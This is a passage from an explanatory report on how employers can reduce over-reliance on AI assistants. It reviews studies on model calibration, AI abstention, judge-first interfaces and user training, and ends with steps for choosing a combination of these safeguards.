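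Some models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having seen a particular object or event. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103 each. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse.

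Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, had the worst score (0.367), so newer models are not always better calibrated than older ones. Before showing staff a model's confidence, an employer should test its calibration on the questions they actually ask.

### Letting the system decline to answer

A system that declines to answer when its confidence is low uses the same information as a confidence label, but the user no longer decides whether to rely on a doubtful answer. In the authorship test, Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 86.6% of those were right. If it had withheld the rest, users would have received 217 right answers and 33 wrong ones out of every 1,000, instead of 270 right and 730 wrong.

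The same rule would have left GPT-6.1 Sol with 84 right answers and 76 wrong ones. That is far better than the 109 right and 891 wrong without the rule, but nearly half of the remaining answers would still be wrong. Naming an author is a very hard task, and on questions that a model usually gets right, the same kind of rule would withhold more right answers for every wrong one it stopped.

Users may also react to the refusals. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, analysed data from 455 people who each made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. The AI declined to advise one group on two of the first six decisions, but advised the other group on all six. It advised both groups on the last two decisions, where the researchers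 measured how often people switched to the option it recommended.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Everyone else | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The effect of declining differed significantly between users who were more and less confident in their skills, though the small fall among the less confident could be chance. Users' actual accuracy before the advice made no significant difference.

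Having the AI sometimes decline to advise seems to have kept confident users from becoming less willing to accept its advice. On decisions they had at first got wrong, their acceptance of advice fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session when the AI always advised, but rose slightly, from 60.6% to 67.2%, when it sometimes declined. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to lower mental effort, and these users did report less effort, but the paper estimates that this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

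The experiment can't show whether declining to advise helps people catch errors, because the AI's advice was always right. The AI also declined at random, although participants had read that it would advise when its input was likely to be useful. People who accept more good advice from a system that sometimes declines may also accept more bad advice. Training can help by explaining that the system may still be wrong when it does answer, and by giving the error rate for those answers.

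### Offering a contrasting answer

A system can also present the case against its own recommendation. Doing so every time may make users doubt right answers as well, so the timing probably matters. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested a system that adapted to how much each user trusted it. Laypeople answered school science questions and doctors diagnosed written cases. On each of 30 problems, they decided alone, saw a simulated AI's advice and its confidence, decided again and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI out of ten.

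Trust strongly affected whether the doctors accepted the AI's diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The adaptive system gave reasons against its advice when users' trust was high and reasons for it when their trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance, which includes both over-reliance and under-reliance, by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. These figures are the best of several results, from groups of only 20 to 30 people. Making people pause before they decided reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance.

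The method would also be hard to use at work. Participants rated their trust after every problem, which few employees would tolerate, and the researchers could not estimate trust accurately from behaviour alone. Trust also changed in response to seeing the correct answers, which most workplaces don't supply.

### Requiring a judgment first

Asking users to commit to an answer before they see the advice requires no confidence signal. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an early test of this idea with AI in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and pick a replacement for it. A simulated AI named the right ingredient three-quarters of the time.

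Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well participants chose the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Designs that made people think |
|---|---|---|---|
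| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three designs cut over-reliance by a quarter, but people using them still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to about 67%, which cancelled most of the benefit.

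These results don't show that judging first works better than the other two designs. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three designs and found no significant differences between them, so waiting or clicking a button may work as well. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so they might switch to another tool if they are free to.

A 2026 trial with preservice teachers at a Chinese university directly compared making a judgment before seeing AI advice with making it afterwards. Participants read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group recorded its own judgment before seeing a recommendation from generative AI, a second saw the recommendation first, and a third worked without AI. Half of the 12 recommendations were misleading. The main analysis covered 218 of the 240 participants.

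When the recommendation was misleading, people who judged before seeing the advice had 1.91 times the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59), compared with people who saw the advice first. For example, if 40% of answers were right among those who saw the advice first, 56% would be right among those who judged first. Those who judged first also had 0.40 times the odds of copying the misleading recommendation completely.

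When the recommendation was good, judging first had no significant effect, but the estimate was for slightly lower accuracy (odds ratio 0.82, interval 0.60 to 1.13). That could matter when most advice is good. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are misleading, and people who see the recommendation before judging are right 80% of the time when it is good. An odds ratio of 0.82 would lower this to about 77%. Judging first would then produce 16 more right answers on the misleading recommendations and about 30 fewer on the good ones. The loss may not exist, but a trial in which half of the advice is bad can't show whether judging first improves accuracy overall when nearly all of the advice is good.

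Judging first also fits well with training, since it is the first step of the practice described earlier. But people who know too little to form a judgment gain little from writing one down.

### What combined safeguards add up to

As an illustration, suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and users catch 40% of the errors. Users miss the other 60, which are 6% of all answers. The table compares the effect of halving the model's errors with the effect of training users to catch 60% of errors.

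| | Wrong answers | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 40% | 60 (6%) |
| Better model | 50 | 40% | 30 (3%) |
| Better model, but users catch fewer of the rarer errors | 50 | 25% | 37.5 (3.75%) |
| Training | 100 | 60% | 40 (4%) |
| Both | 50 | 60% | 20 (2%) |

In this example, halving the errors lets fewer through than training does, even if people become less alert because errors are rarer. Doing both works better than either alone. If rarity reduced trained users' catch rate in the same proportion, from 60% to 37.5%, about 31 errors would get through, compared with 37.5 without training.

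But training is worth less once the model improves. It stops 20 errors per 1,000 answers with the original model and only 10 with the better one, for the same cost. Users who stay alert also raise more false alarms for each error they find. Suppose trained users flag 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Per 1,000 answers, they flag 60 wrong answers and 90 right ones with the original model, so 40% of their flags are justified. With the better model, they flag 30 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so only 24% of their flags are justified.

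A user who replaced every flagged answer would discard 95 right answers to remove 30 wrong ones. Users therefore have to check the answers a better model flags, and each check has to take little enough effort to be worth making when three out of four find no error.

A confidence signal could make those checks more productive. Suppose it marks 200 of the better model's answers as doubtful, and these include 35 of the 50 errors. Users who examine only the marked answers, with the same hit and false alarm rates, catch 21 errors and raise about 17 false alarms. More than half of their flags are correct, and they read a fifth as many answers. But they miss 29 errors instead of 20, mostly because they don't check the 15 that were left unmarked. Where missing an error has serious consequences, users should still examine a random sample of unmarked answers.

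This assumes that users are equally good at spotting the errors that remain. They may be worse, because a better model probably stops making obvious errors first, and because AI help can make people wrong on the same questions as the model, as it seemed to in the study by Shi and colleagues.

### Whether training is worth paying for

The best argument against training is that AI systems now outperform many of the people who would check them. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on portraits that 1,667 adults had judged in an earlier study. GPT-5.6 Sol got 92.8% right, compared with 88.5% for adults in their twenties and 65.9% for those in their sixties. Its sensitivity (d') was 3.1, compared with about 2.4 for young adults. Similarly, in the first physician trial, the model alone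 scored higher than the trained physicians who used it. An employer whose staff are less accurate than the AI they check might gain more from using a second model to check it than from training the staff.

People's sense of when they are right is also hard to improve. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that reduced how much people left their thinking to an assistant. The feedback did not significantly change how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on a final test. The area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.75 for people who received the feedback and 0.70 for those who used AI without it. This comparison covers only about 400 of the 704 participants, because the researchers could not calculate the measure for anyone whose answers were all right or all wrong.

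Copying a well-calibrated AI may not help either. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people practised with probabilities from one of two versions of an AI, and only those who saw the worse-calibrated version became better calibrated. That version gave cautious probabilities, and the people who saw it became more cautious too. Their discrimination improved little or not at all compared with the other group.

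On an art task in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice lowered accuracy from 51% to 34%. The people who did best on the questions with misleading advice tended to do worse on the 19 where the AI was right, so a course that rewarded only resisting bad advice would favour these people.

One reason to train users is that a model with a better average can still give unreliable individual answers and warnings. In the study by Kim and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 identified every AI-generated portrait, but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-generated. Its d' of 3.4 was the highest of all, yet its overall score of 88.6% was no better than that of people in their twenties, who showed little bias towards either answer. Showing the models different labelled examples before the test also changed about one in four of their answers. Anyone who used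 such a system to accuse people of faking their photographs would need to know about its false alarms.

Confidence signals need the same supervision. DeepSeek's model named the wrong author with at least 80% confidence in 5.1% of all its answers, about as often as it named the right author at any confidence level. Participants in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment could have ignored signals like these, but they followed them. If a confidence display replaced training, people would over-rely on the display instead of the answer.

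A checker also doesn't have to be better than the AI at the whole task. Someone who couldn't have written a contract summary may still open the contract and notice that the summary gives the wrong date. The checker needs access to different evidence and the skill to use it. A second AI model can provide these too, but only if its mistakes differ from the first model's, and someone still has to decide which is right when the two models disagree.

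On balance, general courses that teach people to be wary of AI are hard to justify when the system is usually right and its users have no good way to check its answers. Funding is easier to justify for training specific to the system in use. Such a course would teach users what the system's confidence signal means, which questions that signal has been wrong on, and how to check an answer against a source the model did not supply.

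### Choosing a combination

The right combination of user training and system changes depends on what users know, how much harm a missed error would do and whether anyone can find out the correct answers. An employer could consider these in that order.

1. Find out whether users can recognise the errors at all. Give some of them a sample of right and wrong answers, their usual sources and plenty of time. If they still can't find the errors, neither vigilance training nor judging first will do much. The system should decline such questions or pass them to someone who knows the subject. If users find errors here but miss them in daily work, training and changes to the interface both have something to improve.

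2. Estimate what a missed error costs, and what a false alarm costs. For low-cost errors, it may be enough to show the system's measured error rate for that type of question and teach people how to read it. For costly errors that users can recognise, have them record a judgment first, train them to check against independent sources, and make sure they don't start rejecting good advice. If one error could be disastrous, require a second qualified person to reach a judgment without seeing the AI's answer.

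3. Find out whether anyone can establish the correct answers for a sample of real questions, and how soon. If so, use them to test the confidence signal, decide when the system should decline, and give users feedback. If not, leave out percentages that no one can verify, and limit the system to work whose results users can check in another way, such as by running a piece of code or reading a cited law. When errors are costly and nothing can be checked, don't let the AI's answer decide the matter.

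4. Test the combination before paying for all of it. Randomly assign users to the training, the system change, both or neither, and compare how many wrong and right answers each group flags. None of the experiments above separated the two in this way. The group that receives both may do little better than the group with only the system change, in which case the employer can save the cost of the course. Repeat the test when the model changes.
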